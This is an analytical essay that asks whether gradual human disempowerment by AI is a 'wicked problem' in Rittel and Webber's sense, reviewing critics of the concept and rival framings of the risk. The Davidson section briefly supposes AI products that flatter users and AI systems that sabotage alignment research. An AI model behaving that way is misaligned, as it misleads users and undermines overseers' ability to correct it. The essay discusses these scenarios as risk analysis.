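# Is Gradual AI Disempowerment a Wicked Problem? A Test Against Rittel and Webber's Ten Criteria

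## The ten criteria and the gradual loss of human influence

A wicked problem is a planning problem that nobody can state completely or recognise as solved. The design theorist Horst Rittel coined the term in the 1960s, and in 1973 he and the city planner Melvin Webber published a list of ten properties of such problems. "Wicked" here means tricky or malignant, not immoral. An equation, by contrast, is a tame problem because a person can write it down in full and anyone competent can check the answer.

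Gradual disempowerment, a newer idea from the study of AI risk, is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought in them. Whether this is a wicked problem depends on its structure, so one can answer the question without knowing how likely the loss is. The answer affects what people can expect from working on the problem. Enough skilled effort usually solves a tame problem, but people may put a great deal of effort into a wicked one without being able to say that it is solved.

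### The 1973 paper and its targets

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) addressed American planners and other professionals who had lost the public's confidence. It began as a contribution to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston in December 1969. By then Americans were protesting, in court and in the streets, against redevelopment projects, highway routes, school programmes and styles of policing. The timing seemed odd, since the professions were only just getting good at their work. Rittel and Webber argued that the professions had already dealt with the relatively easy problems. They had paved the streets, piped clean water into almost every building and put a school in almost every district. Nearly everyone had agreed that dirty water was bad, so a city could leave the water supply to engineers and ask only that they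 provide it cheaply. On the problems that remained, people disagreed about the aim and wanted to know who would gain and who would lose.

Rittel and Webber's narrower target was systems analysis, which models a policy area as a set of connected parts and searches for the most efficient plan. It was used mainly in military and space programmes, and its textbooks divided a project into phases: understand the mission, gather information, analyse it, and work out a solution. During the 1960s American officials tried to analyse goals in the same systematic way. In 1960 Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, urged analysts to examine objectives as professionally as they examined their models. President Eisenhower's Commission on National Goals published its report the same year. Government agencies then adopted PPBS, a planning and budgeting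 method that required them to spell out the outcomes they wanted. Rittel and Webber thought that very little of this had worked, and that goals had proved harder to find than the means of achieving them.

Rittel had tried out the idea in a seminar some years earlier, and the systems theorist Churchman (1967) first put it into print in *Wicked Problems*, an editorial for the journal *Management Science*. According to Churchman, Rittel meant social problems that are badly formulated, with confusing information and many clients and decision makers whose values conflict. Rittel also complained that practitioners of operations research, the use of mathematical models to run military and business operations, would carve off a piece of a wicked problem, find a rational solution to that piece and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager.

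In their 1973 paper, Rittel and Webber give three examples of tame problems, which are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each, the task is clear, and so is whether someone has completed it. A chess player who thinks she has found mate in five can show the moves to another player, who can look for a flaw. Rittel and Webber contrast these with wicked problems such as choosing a freeway route, adjusting a tax rate, revising a school curriculum and fighting street crime. An engineer can estimate how many cars a freeway will carry, but a city can't use such an estimate to determine whether people living along the route should bear the noise and demolition for the sake of people driving through.

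These examples are deliberately ordinary. Rittel and Webber held that wicked problems include "nearly all public policy issues". Churchman had the same impression after the seminar, and remarked that non-wicked problems seemed to exist only in places of play such as nursery school and academia. Because the category is so broad, we learn little from classifying gradual disempowerment as wicked. If setting a tax rate is a wicked problem, it would be surprising if keeping human influence over a whole civilisation were not. It is more informative to ask which of the ten properties gradual disempowerment has, and whether it has any of them to a greater degree than setting a tax rate does.

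### The list

In their original order, and in plainer words than the original, the ten criteria are these:

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation: nobody can set down all the information needed to solve it before having some solution in mind.
2. It has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
3. Its solutions are good-or-bad, not true-or-false.
4. There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution, because the consequences go on spreading.
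5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation": planners cannot learn by trial and error, and every attempt counts.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, or all the moves that a plan may include.
7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique.
8. Every wicked problem can count as a symptom of another problem.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
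10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

The heading of the third criterion has "good-or-bad" in the 1973 text and "better or worse" in many later lists. The change has some basis in the original, since Rittel and Webber add below the heading that people are more likely to call a proposal "better or worse", or "good enough", than simply good or bad. The two phrases still differ in meaning, because someone can think one policy is better than another and also think both are bad.

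Readers have also objected to the list as a whole. Some would merge the ten criteria into four or five, though the Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* defends keeping all ten. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos doubt that the concept helps people think about the future at all, in an article that the Institute for Futures Studies presents in *The wicked, wicked problems*.

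### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of catastrophe from AI describe a very capable system or group of systems suddenly seizing control. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a slow catastrophe. AI improves in small steps, and companies, governments and private people adopt it because it is useful to them. In the end people have lost their influence, although no machine took it from them by force. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that this could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against people or seeking power, which is the problem most AI safety researchers work on.

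The argument rests on six claims. The first is that large societal systems, such as economies and governments, currently serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so. Kulveit and colleagues need only a modest version of this claim, that these systems mostly produce things people want and would do so less if certain conditions changed.

Their second claim specifies those conditions. People keep societal systems in line partly through explicit control, which means deliberate acts such as voting, striking, protesting and choosing what to buy. They also rely on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers with incomes, clerks who turn up and soldiers who follow orders, and it will run short of all three if it ruins its population. Even a ruler who cares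 nothing for public opinion therefore has some reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably healthy. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because it works without any citizen intending or noticing it, and because no large society has yet existed without it.

The third claim follows fairly directly. As AI takes over human labour and thought, it weakens implicit alignment, because institutions need people less. Less obviously, it also weakens explicit control, much of which depends on the same need. A strike stops production only if the strikers were doing the work. Shoppers influence what firms make in proportion to what they can spend, and most people's spending money comes from wages. Even voting depends on human labour, because an election result binds a government only as long as officials, police and soldiers act on it, and AI could come to do their jobs.

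The three systems that Kulveit and colleagues examine depend on people in somewhat different ways. The economy depends on them for both labour and demand, so production follows human wants. The state depends on them for revenue, administration and force. Culture depends on them because stories, customs and political ideas have so far spread only through human minds. This roughly limits how far a culture can drift from what its members can live with, since an idea that destroys the people who hold it tends to die out with them. Once AI systems write much of what people read, choose what to show them and keep them company, the spread of an idea can depend less on whether it benefits the people who hold it. This part of the case seems more speculative than the economic part, because nobody has a measure of cultural drift comparable to the share of national income that goes to wages.

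The fourth claim is that AI will widen existing misalignments, which are gaps between what an institution or an AI system pursues and what people want. Markets and governments already reward some conduct that harms people. For example, a firm can profit from a habit-forming product, and an agency can meet its targets while neglecting the public it serves. Human employees pursue these rewards imperfectly because some are lazy, some have scruples, and some talk to journalists. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue the same rewards more effectively.

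The next claim is that losses of human influence in one system spread to the others. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells about itself, and changes in culture alter how people vote and what they buy. This step matters because people normally use one system to repair a failure in another. Workers who lose out in the market vote for redistribution, for example, and citizens whose government ignores them organise through churches, unions or the press. If the three systems were failing separately, two of them might at any time work well enough to repair the third. But if the owners of automated firms pay for the campaigns and AI systems produce most of the political commentary, the usual means of repair weaken along with the system they were supposed to repair.

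The last of the six claims is that people end up disempowered, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and that the loss becomes effectively irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, whether or not anybody dies.

### Degrees of loss

Disempowerment in this sense can be relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment leaves people well off but shrinks their share of influence. They might live comfortably on payments from a vastly richer automated economy but have no say in its direction. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. The difference matters for designing remedies. A guaranteed income, for example, would protect people against poverty while it lasted, but would not by itself give them a say in whether it continued.

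*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently damage civilisation, defines the relative case more exactly. It describes a world in which people are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It represents effective human agency by a quantity $H_{\text{agency}}$, which runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). A low value at one moment does not amount to permanent disempowerment, which requires both that people have lost their influence and that they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The second condition excludes ordinary delegation, in which people hand decisions to doctors, pension funds and autopilots but keep the power to change the instructions or take the job back. The scale is shorthand, and assigning a value on it requires first judging which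 forms of influence matter and whose.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three ways people can lose power to AI, which the philosopher Adam Bales set out in 2024. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the main part in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment mostly involves disenfranchisement, with incapacitation following in the absolute case, and does not require domination.

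80,000 Hours notes disagreement over both how serious gradual disempowerment is and what anyone could do about it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is a gap in the argument, because building advanced AI takes enormous investment, political permission and functioning supply chains, and a society that is losing its jobs and tax base might fail to keep supplying them. An interruption would not necessarily give people their influence back, but it could give them time, and the claim that the loss is irreversible depends on people not having that time.

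### The problem under test

Rittel and Webber's ten criteria apply to planning problems, in which someone wants to close the gap between how things are and how they ought to be. The planning problem here is how to keep human influence once institutions no longer need people. The criteria do not apply to the question of whether gradual disempowerment will happen, which has a true or false answer even if nobody can know it yet. Someone who puts the chance of disempowerment at five per cent faces the same planning problem as someone who puts it at eighty, though the two will differ over how much to spend on it.

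The "solutions" to this problem are policies, institutions and technical measures, ranging from tax law to methods for estimating how much influence people have already lost. A technique that makes an AI system do exactly what its operator asks is at most part of a solution, since under the disempowerment argument people might lose their influence even if such techniques work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, the goal is to preserve people's influence over outcomes, and controlling AI systems is one possible means of doing so.

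Power concentration is a related but distinct problem, in which a few people gain control while most lose it. In gradual disempowerment everyone loses control, eventually including the executives and officials who seemed to be gaining it. The same events could lead to either result, and for some years an observer might be unable to tell which was under way. But the two problems differ in who has a reason to resist them. A small group that expects to gain control will not see power concentration as a problem, but it would have strong reason to fear gradual disempowerment if it believed the threat was real.

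The comparison with the planners of 1973 is imperfect in two ways. First, planners could observe street crime and bad housing, whereas most of the gap that worries Kulveit and colleagues lies in the future. Second, a city that wanted a freeway employed a planner to decide where it should go, but no office has the job of preserving human influence over civilisation. For this problem, "the planner" therefore has to mean anyone in a position to choose a remedy, whether a legislature, a regulator, an AI developer, or several of these acting together.

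Such a planner would not meet the ten criteria in their numbered order. The lack of a stopping rule is second on the list, for example, but the planner would meet it only after proposing a solution. The planner first has to state the problem, which has no definitive formulation. The next step is to explain the problem, which may be a symptom of a larger one and has rival explanations. To choose a remedy, the planner must consider options that nobody can fully list and decide how far a possibly unique problem resembles earlier ones. The planner must then judge whether the choice is good or bad, and by whose standards. To check the results, the planner would want a test and a sign that the work is finished. Finally, the planner has to act, with only one shot at each attempt and no right to be wrong.

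Rittel and Webber would have distrusted this sequence. It closely resembles the phases in systems-engineering textbooks, and they denied that anyone can finish understanding a wicked problem before starting to solve it. The sequence is still useful for taking the criteria one at a time. If a planner cannot complete one step without having already taken a later one, that is evidence that the problem is wicked.

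## What it takes to meet a criterion

Whether a problem meets the seventh criterion, that every wicked problem is essentially unique, depends on what "unique" means. Rittel and Webber warned planners against copying San Francisco's subway in another city, since differences in commuting habits and housing might far outweigh the similarities. Arrhenius and Roussos (2025), in *De lömska lömska problemen*, accept that nobody could build a subway in San Francisco from Stockholm's drawings, but reply that engineers can still learn from Stockholm. They add that every patient is unique too, and that medicine works because patients are similar enough. Building a subway is a unique problem if that means it differs from other problems in ways that matter, but not if it means that no lesson carries over.

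### Strict and loose readings

Arrhenius and Roussos find that much of the list can likewise be read broadly or narrowly. On a broad reading, they argue, all social problems are wicked, and on a narrow one almost none are. Churchman came away from Rittel's seminar with the broad view. The political scientist Guy Peters, whom Arrhenius and Roussos cite for the narrow one, requires a wicked problem to have all ten properties plus two he adds, and he thinks governments face relatively few such problems.

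A strict reading uses a criterion's full 1973 wording, including the explanation Rittel and Webber gave under its heading. A loose reading keeps only the part that most policy problems would satisfy. The two readings of the ten criteria are roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Nobody can describe the problem fully without first knowing every conceivable solution | People describe the problem differently |
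| 2. No stopping rule | Nothing could show that the planner has understood or solved it | Work stops when the money or time runs out |
| 3. Good-or-bad, not true-or-false | People judge remedies by different values, and nobody has the authority to settle which judgement is correct | Values affect what people think of a remedy |
| 4. No immediate or ultimate test | Consequences continue without limit and could at any time outweigh the gains | Results take a while to appear |
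| 5. One-shot operation | Planners cannot try a remedy without lasting consequences, so they cannot learn by trial and error | Every attempt costs something |
| 6. No list of solutions | Nobody can prove that planners have considered every solution, or say which moves are permissible | There are many options |
| 7. Essentially unique | No principles of solution fit a whole class of such problems | The problem differs from others in some respects |
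| 8. Symptom of another problem | There is always a higher-level problem, and logic cannot fix the level at which to intervene | The problem has causes |
| 9. Many explanations | No procedure can identify the correct explanation, and the chosen one determines the remedy | The problem has several causes |
| 10. No right to be wrong | Planners answer for the consequences of a mistake, without the immunity scientists have when a hypothesis fails | Mistakes hurt people |

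Arrhenius and Roussos go through most of the criteria one by one and object that some are too easy to meet. To them, the first, third, fourth, sixth and eighth seem to hold for all social policy problems. The second also holds for trivial problems, because analysts run out of time and money on those too. The fourth may hold for every human action, since nobody can trace all the effects of anything they do. Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness, and Rittel and Webber gave no reason to think that only some problems have it.

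The complaint about the fifth, seventh and ninth criteria is that Rittel and Webber claimed too much. A city can correct a badly built motorway, economists now test policies in field experiments, and criminologists can work out which combination of causes best fits the evidence. Arrhenius and Roussos see the tenth criterion as only a further acknowledgement that planning has ethical consequences.

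If they are right, people learn very little from the bare statement that a problem is wicked, since the ten criteria behind it could all be truisms. The complaints apply less to a verdict that comes with an explanation of how each criterion was interpreted. For example, interpreting "gradual disempowerment is unique" as "no principle that has worked on another problem would work on this one" turns a nearly empty statement into a definite claim, which someone could disprove by finding such a principle.

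Ignorance alone doesn't make a problem wicked. A chemist who hasn't worked out the structure of a compound has a tame problem, because she would recognise the answer and other chemists could check it. Much about gradual disempowerment is unknown simply because it lies in the future or because few people have studied it. It strictly meets a criterion only if the difficulty that criterion describes would remain after someone had done the research.

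### Street crime as the comparison

Rittel and Webber compared wicked problems with equations and chess puzzles, and almost any policy problem looks wicked by that comparison. Arrhenius and Roussos object that the contrast depends on a false picture of science. The tame problem, with its clear categories, countable solutions and stopping rule, comes from a simplified model of engineering, which Rittel and Webber seem to have equated with science in general. Natural scientists also work on questions that are hard to define and answers that are hard to test. For example, when climate modellers estimate how far the planet will eventually warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide, their technical choices have moral and political consequences. Social scientists have spent decades studying what causes social problems and how policies affect them. That record is hard to reconcile with Rittel and Webber's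 claim that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is "bound to fail".

The objection seems right about the contrast, but it doesn't refute the individual criteria. Planners may be unable to test their remedies, even if Rittel and Webber were wrong to think that scientists never have this problem. Another policy problem is a better comparison for gradual disempowerment than a scientific one.

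Street crime is a good comparison because Rittel and Webber used it to illustrate their ninth criterion, listing explanations people give for it, such as too few police, too many police, inadequate laws, too many guns and a lack of opportunity. It is also an ordinary problem, which cities have long managed with varying success but never eliminated. If gradual disempowerment meets a criterion that street crime doesn't meet, or meets to a clearly lesser degree, that fit distinguishes it from an ordinary problem.

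The comparison can change a verdict in either direction. People also disagree about what counts as a good remedy for street crime, so disagreement about remedies for disempowerment could be real without setting the problem apart. A loose fit with a criterion might still distinguish the problem if the difference in degree were large. For example, every policy has delayed effects, but a delay of two generations calls for a different kind of planning than a delay of two years.

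Street crime is an imperfect comparison. Police forces have recorded it for generations in thousands of cities, while gradual disempowerment has hardly any record, so some apparent differences in structure will only reflect how much more people have observed of street crime. Street crime is also fairly easy to differ from, since it lacks several features that gradual disempowerment shares with climate change, including global scale and long delays. A distinguishing fit therefore separates gradual disempowerment from ordinary policy problems, but other problems may still resemble it.

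### A category or a matter of degree

Several critics doubt that wicked problems form a category at all. Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, examined climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing (breaking up underground rock to extract gas) because scientific knowledge is central to all three. They found that political conflict and people's values largely drove policy on these problems, which should have been tamer than most if social problems were wicked and technical ones tame. Climate scientists broadly agree that human emissions are warming the planet, and governments have had an enormous amount of research to draw on, but climate change has become no less wicked.

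Newman and Head conclude that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, that wickedness is a spectrum, and that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve it. If they are right, technical research alone is unlikely to make gradual disempowerment tame. Even if researchers could measure exactly how much influence people had lost to AI systems, legislators would still have to argue about how much loss was acceptable and who should bear it. But technology does sometimes shrink a dispute. Newman and Head cite Nancy Roberts's suggestion that fuel cells might turn a conflict over car use into the more technical matter of fitting the cells and their recharging stations into the transport system.

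Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, go further and reject the concept. They argue that the policy sciences already had better accounts of public problems before 1973. They propose replacing wickedness with "problematicity", the distance between people inquiring into a problem. This distance is mainly political and consists of differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. It becomes a serious obstacle only when people explicitly maintain wide differences, so that they can't reach even partial answers. Practitioners deal with it by breaking a problem into sub-questions, closing some and reopening others, until they have partial answers they can act on.

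This proposal fills a gap that Arrhenius and Roussos also noticed. Rittel and Webber's list leaves out political conflict, although problems differ greatly in how much of it they provoke. In some countries, parties fight bitterly over the climate. Eutrophication, the over-fertilising of lakes and seas, is also a complex problem but causes much less conflict. Political distance can't replace the whole list, however. If every government, AI company and voter agreed tomorrow that people should keep their influence over the economy and the state, problematicity would fall sharply and the third criterion would matter less. But they would still have to act without knowing whether they could undo a mistake, which is the problem the fifth criterion describes.

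Survey evidence also weighs against treating wicked problems as a strict category. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts and found that they saw few if any policy problems as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. They conclude that the concept is not much use for sorting problems strictly, but that the presence or absence of particular attributes can still help people understand a problem and design a response. The survey measures experts' perceptions, and experts may misjudge the structure of a problem. But if they had read all ten attributes loosely, they would have found the full set in many problems, so they probably held at least some of the attributes to a more demanding standard.

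The main defence of the concept concedes much of this. In *Forty years of wicked problems literature*, Head (2019) agrees with Rittel and Webber that more data cannot settle a conflict of values, and shares their doubts about purely technical approaches to contested problems. But he thinks they never worked out how planners should do better, and that later scholars relied too much on the division between wicked and tame problems. He would place wicked features on a continuum or in a typology, and draw on later policy research on how people frame problems and how governments design and carry out policies. On the LSE Impact Blog (2022), he accepts that officials can settle some administrative and technical issues quickly if they agree on the evidence and have little conflict over values, but he argues that standard procedures fail on big problems that combine complexity, divergent values and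 uncertain knowledge.

Head advises judging governments by how well they manage such problems, since they can rarely solve them. Arrhenius and Roussos would presumably answer that this is true of most policy and needs no special word. They call "wicked" a dramatic label with no clear consequences for research or policy. They have the stronger argument about the label, because it adds little to Head's own continuum. The two sides are closer on the individual features than they sound. Even Peters, who thinks scholars abuse the concept, recommended Head's *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* as essential reading.

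One dissenting paper, *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems*, treats wicked and tame as different types of difficulty, not degrees of it. It explains them with two ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Variety is the range of possibilities open in a situation, and constraint is whatever narrows that range. On this account, wickedness arises from the many ways people can perceive the parts of a problem and respond to them, not from the problem itself. That would make it risky to call gradual disempowerment wicked once and for all, because the answer could change with who is dealing with it or what they are free to do.

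### Why a score out of ten misleads

If wickedness comes in degrees, one could measure it by counting how many of the ten criteria a problem meets, but such a count has several faults. The most basic is that Rittel and Webber's criteria are not independent of one another. Arrhenius and Roussos report that counting is nonetheless common practice. They also describe a typical use of the list, an article on plastic pollution that checks the problem against the ten criteria to establish that it is wicked.

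The second criterion mostly follows from the first. Rittel and Webber argued that planners have no stopping rule because understanding a wicked problem and solving it are the same process, and nothing shows when a planner understands enough. They added a separate reason, that chains of cause and effect in open systems never end. A problem that could be formulated completely would therefore fail the first criterion and lose most of the grounds for meeting the second.

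The ninth criterion depends on two others. Someone who blames street crime on a shortage of police can usually explain away evidence to the contrary. Rittel and Webber held that no decisive test could rule out such an explanation, because the problem is essentially unique (the seventh criterion) and planners have no opportunity for rigorous experiments (close to the fifth). A good precedent for gradual disempowerment would therefore weaken the case for both the seventh and ninth criteria, and safe experiments would weaken the case for both the fifth and ninth. A count of the criteria might make either discovery look like two separate pieces of good news.

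Very different problems can also get the same score. A problem that meets the first, second, third and sixth criteria scores four, and so does one that meets the fourth, fifth, seventh and tenth. People facing the first problem can't agree on what they want or list their options, and they would do well to spend time debating. People facing the second may agree completely on the aim, but they have no precedent and no second chance, so they need to act carefully. The total also depends on how strictly the criteria are read. Someone who read them all loosely would give ten out of ten to gradual disempowerment, street crime and most other problems that a city council deals with.

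The criteria overlap, and Arrhenius and Roussos list several attempts to merge them. Roberts reduced the ten to disagreement about the problem and disagreement about its solutions. Head and John Alford used complexity, diversity and uncertainty, and Duco Bannink and Willem Trommel used factual complexity and conflict over norms. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*, prefer three dilemmas from the final paragraph of the 1973 paper. These are that a society cannot agree on a theory of the common good, that no better method of planning can remove the wickedness of problems, and that demands for equality conflict with the plurality of groups and values.

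The Nautilus Institute defends the full list by arguing that each criterion records a more or less specific frustration that Rittel and Webber had met in planning. This fits a point that Arrhenius and Roussos take from the policy scholar Catrien Termeer, who holds that the ten statements began as arguments against a supposedly rational approach to planning and that readers only later treated them as characteristics of a type of problem. If the statements began as arguments, they can overlap without any of them being redundant.

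For gradual disempowerment, there is a more practical reason to keep all ten criteria. None of the shorter sets from Roberts, from Head and Alford, or from Bannink and Trommel treats irreversibility separately, and the claim that the loss of influence becomes effectively irreversible is central to the disempowerment argument. A planner who used only complexity, diversity and uncertainty could miss the feature that most distinguishes the problem. Pesch and Vermaas's second dilemma assumes that the problems are wicked, so it can't help determine whether a particular problem is. It is better to keep the ten, note where one depends on another, and leave out a total of how many are met.

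### Earlier uses of the list on AI

Scholars had connected AI with wicked problems well before anyone set out the argument for gradual disempowerment. *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (Gruetzemacher, 2018) lists the ten properties but, following the management scholar John Camillus, describes them as aids to judgement rather than objective tests. It relies instead on four features that Kelly Levin and colleagues had proposed for "super wicked" problems such as climate change: time is running out, no central authority exists, the people trying to end the problem are also causing it, and decision makers give too little weight to the future.

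Gruetzemacher applied these features to three problems: job losses from automation, the military use of AI, and the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, humanlike abilities). He found all four features in each and argued that the problems were entangled. Mass unemployment, for instance, might bring populists to power, with unpredictable effects on AI policy. Of the three, job losses are the closest to gradual disempowerment. No intergovernmental body was responsible for the effects of mass automation, and he expected any country that regulated it to harm its own economy.

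The four features describe gradual disempowerment quite well, but they aren't among the ten criteria and can't replace them. "Time is running out" also depends on forecasts. Two people who agreed entirely about the problem's structure would disagree about whether it was super wicked if one expected AI to replace most human work in five years and the other in fifty. Gruetzemacher saw one large difference between AI and climate change, which was that cooperation benefits everyone only in the case of climate. That seems true of a race for military or commercial advantage. It is less true of gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, because the winners of the race eventually lose their influence too.

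*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) considers whether hard problems in AI are wicked in the sense of unsolvable. It reviews the problems listed by AI2050, a research programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, which include aligning AI systems with human goals, dealing with economic disruption, governing the technology well and ensuring that everyone can take part. Gradual disempowerment overlaps with all of these. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is hope for partial solutions to suitably sharpened versions of the problems. Whether a wicked problem must also be intractable is a separate question, but their conclusion suggests that such a problem need not be hopeless.

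Making a goal more precise can leave out part of the problem. A government might replace "keep human influence over the economy" with "keep wages above half of national income". Officials could measure progress towards the wage target and might meet it while people kept losing influence over what the economy produced. Churchman criticised in his 1967 editorial this habit of solving one piece of a wicked problem. Head likewise warns that governments cannot tame a wicked problem by breaking it into small projects.

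The most recent of these works, *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), treats wickedness as a matter of degree. This position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning sorts problems into four groups: tame, value-contested, knowledge-deficient and fully wicked. It classifies the problems people apply AI to, such as conservation, not the problem of AI itself. Turning a wind farm's turbines to produce the most energy is tame because the aim is clear and engineers can measure the result directly. Using AI to monitor biodiversity is not tame because people dispute the aims and the monitoring changes how they use the land.

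For tame problems, developers can follow standard practice. For problems where people disagree about values, Pérez-Ortiz recommends mapping the system and showing the trade-offs between aims. For those where knowledge is lacking, she recommends foresight and plans that hold up under deep uncertainty. Fully wicked problems need all of this, along with continued monitoring and the ability to revise earlier measures. That last requirement is hard to meet for gradual disempowerment, because people can revise a policy only while they still have the influence to do so.

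## Whether the problem has a definitive formulation

Rittel and Webber's first criterion is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. They argued that the information needed to understand such a problem depends on one's ideas for solving it. If gradual disempowerment meets this criterion, a planner who wanted to preserve human influence could not completely state the problem she was trying to solve.

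### From poverty to therapy training

Planners can't collect every fact about a society, so they have to ask particular questions. Their questions depend on how they currently understand the problem and what they think they might do about it. To gather all the relevant information beforehand, they would have to anticipate every question, which would require already knowing every conceivable solution.

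Rittel and Webber illustrated this with poverty. Suppose a planner defines poverty as low income. She then has to ask what causes low income, which might be a weak regional economy or a lack of skills among workers. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem now includes the schools, and she has to find out what is wrong with them. If it is poor mental health, she needs facts about the health services instead. Once she decides that those services lack community centres, she has more or less decided to provide them. If the centres exist but provide poor treatment, the remedy becomes better training for therapists. She makes each description more precise by naming something to fix. Rittel and Webber concluded that formulating a wicked problem and thinking of a solution are the same process.

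The argument doesn't fully prove that. A government that blames poverty on a lack of skills can still send people money, so naming a cause doesn't settle the remedy. People solving tame problems also choose their questions based on the answers they suspect. A chemist chooses her next test based on the structure she suspects a compound has, but her problem is still to find that structure, whichever guess she is testing. The poverty planner's problem changed from one about incomes to one about therapists. The test for gradual disempowerment is therefore whether considering a remedy changes the problem itself, not just which facts people look up.

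### Four descriptions of disempowerment

For Kulveit and colleagues, the problem is the loss of implicit alignment. They define a societal system's alignment as how well it satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". They cite the rentier state as one precedent for this loss. Such a state is funded by oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes on its citizens, so it can give them less attention.

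Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could enable coups, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate problem from misalignment and power concentration. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the idea a useful lens on both. His economic argument is that people will stop earning wages but some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Most people might lose out badly, but the owners would not.

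He makes a similar argument about the state. A fairly small number of people run the leading governments and AI companies, and if developers have solved alignment, those people can have truthful advisers far more intelligent than themselves. He finds it hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

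That leaves the case where AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Davidson suspects this would not last, because people could set millions of very fast AI researchers to work on alignment. Those systems would either make progress or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be the familiar problem of power-seeking AI. But when he tried to build the best case against his view, it persuaded him more than he had expected. In that scenario, hundreds of firms sell AI products that flatter their users, people adopt ideologies that excuse handing over resources, and those who object hold a shrinking share of the wealth.

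The lens argument is more convincing as a claim about who ends up without power than as a reason to drop the problem. Davidson accepts that a small elite could end up in control without anyone trying to seize power, because its members let competition continue unchecked. Laws against coups would do little to prevent that. So even if the outcome is power concentration, a planner may need different remedies when it happens this way.

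*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, gives a much narrower description. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the skill matters for seeing reality accurately, making authentic value judgements or acting on one's values, so a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

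Sharma and colleagues chose this definition partly because they could measure it. Privacy restrictions limited them to single chat transcripts, which can't show whether humanity is losing influence over the economy. By their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. A population could therefore lose its influence over the state and remain situationally empowered, as long as people knew what had happened.

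*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the problem by its endpoint, a loss of influence that people have no realistic means of reversing. It gives the chance of avoiding that endpoint a quantity of its own, separate from how much influence people have now. If $F$ is a hazardous process involving AI and $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of agency, then

$$P(E_{\text{agency}} \mid F) = 1 - Q_{\text{agency}},$$

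where $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people keep their influence or regain it. A society might have little influence today and good prospects of recovering it, or the reverse. The definition leaves open how influence should be divided among people, so it doesn't settle whether rule by a few well-informed owners would count.

### A fall in labour's share of income

Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a country's output doubled over fifteen years while labour's share fell from 60 to 40 per cent, workers as a group would earn a third more, but their share of the economy would be a third smaller. With output starting at 100, wages would rise from 60 to 80 and all other income from 40 to 120. A planner would look for different facts under each of the four descriptions of the problem.

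| Description of the problem | Data it calls for | Remedy it already implies |
|---|---|---|
| Lost implicit alignment (Kulveit and colleagues) | How much tax revenue still comes from wages, what share of GDP goes to AI, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make | Keep institutions dependent on people, or give people control that doesn't rest on being needed |
| Misalignment and power concentration (Davidson) | Who receives the other 120, and whether AI systems act for their owners | Spread ownership, tax AI income and improve alignment |
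| Distorted beliefs, values and actions (Sharma and colleagues) | Whether people understand what is happening to their incomes, and whether their decisions about it reflect their own values | Change how AI assistants advise people |
| Permanent loss of agency (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*) | Whether people can still change the rules on tax, ownership and the use of AI | Protect the means of reversing course |

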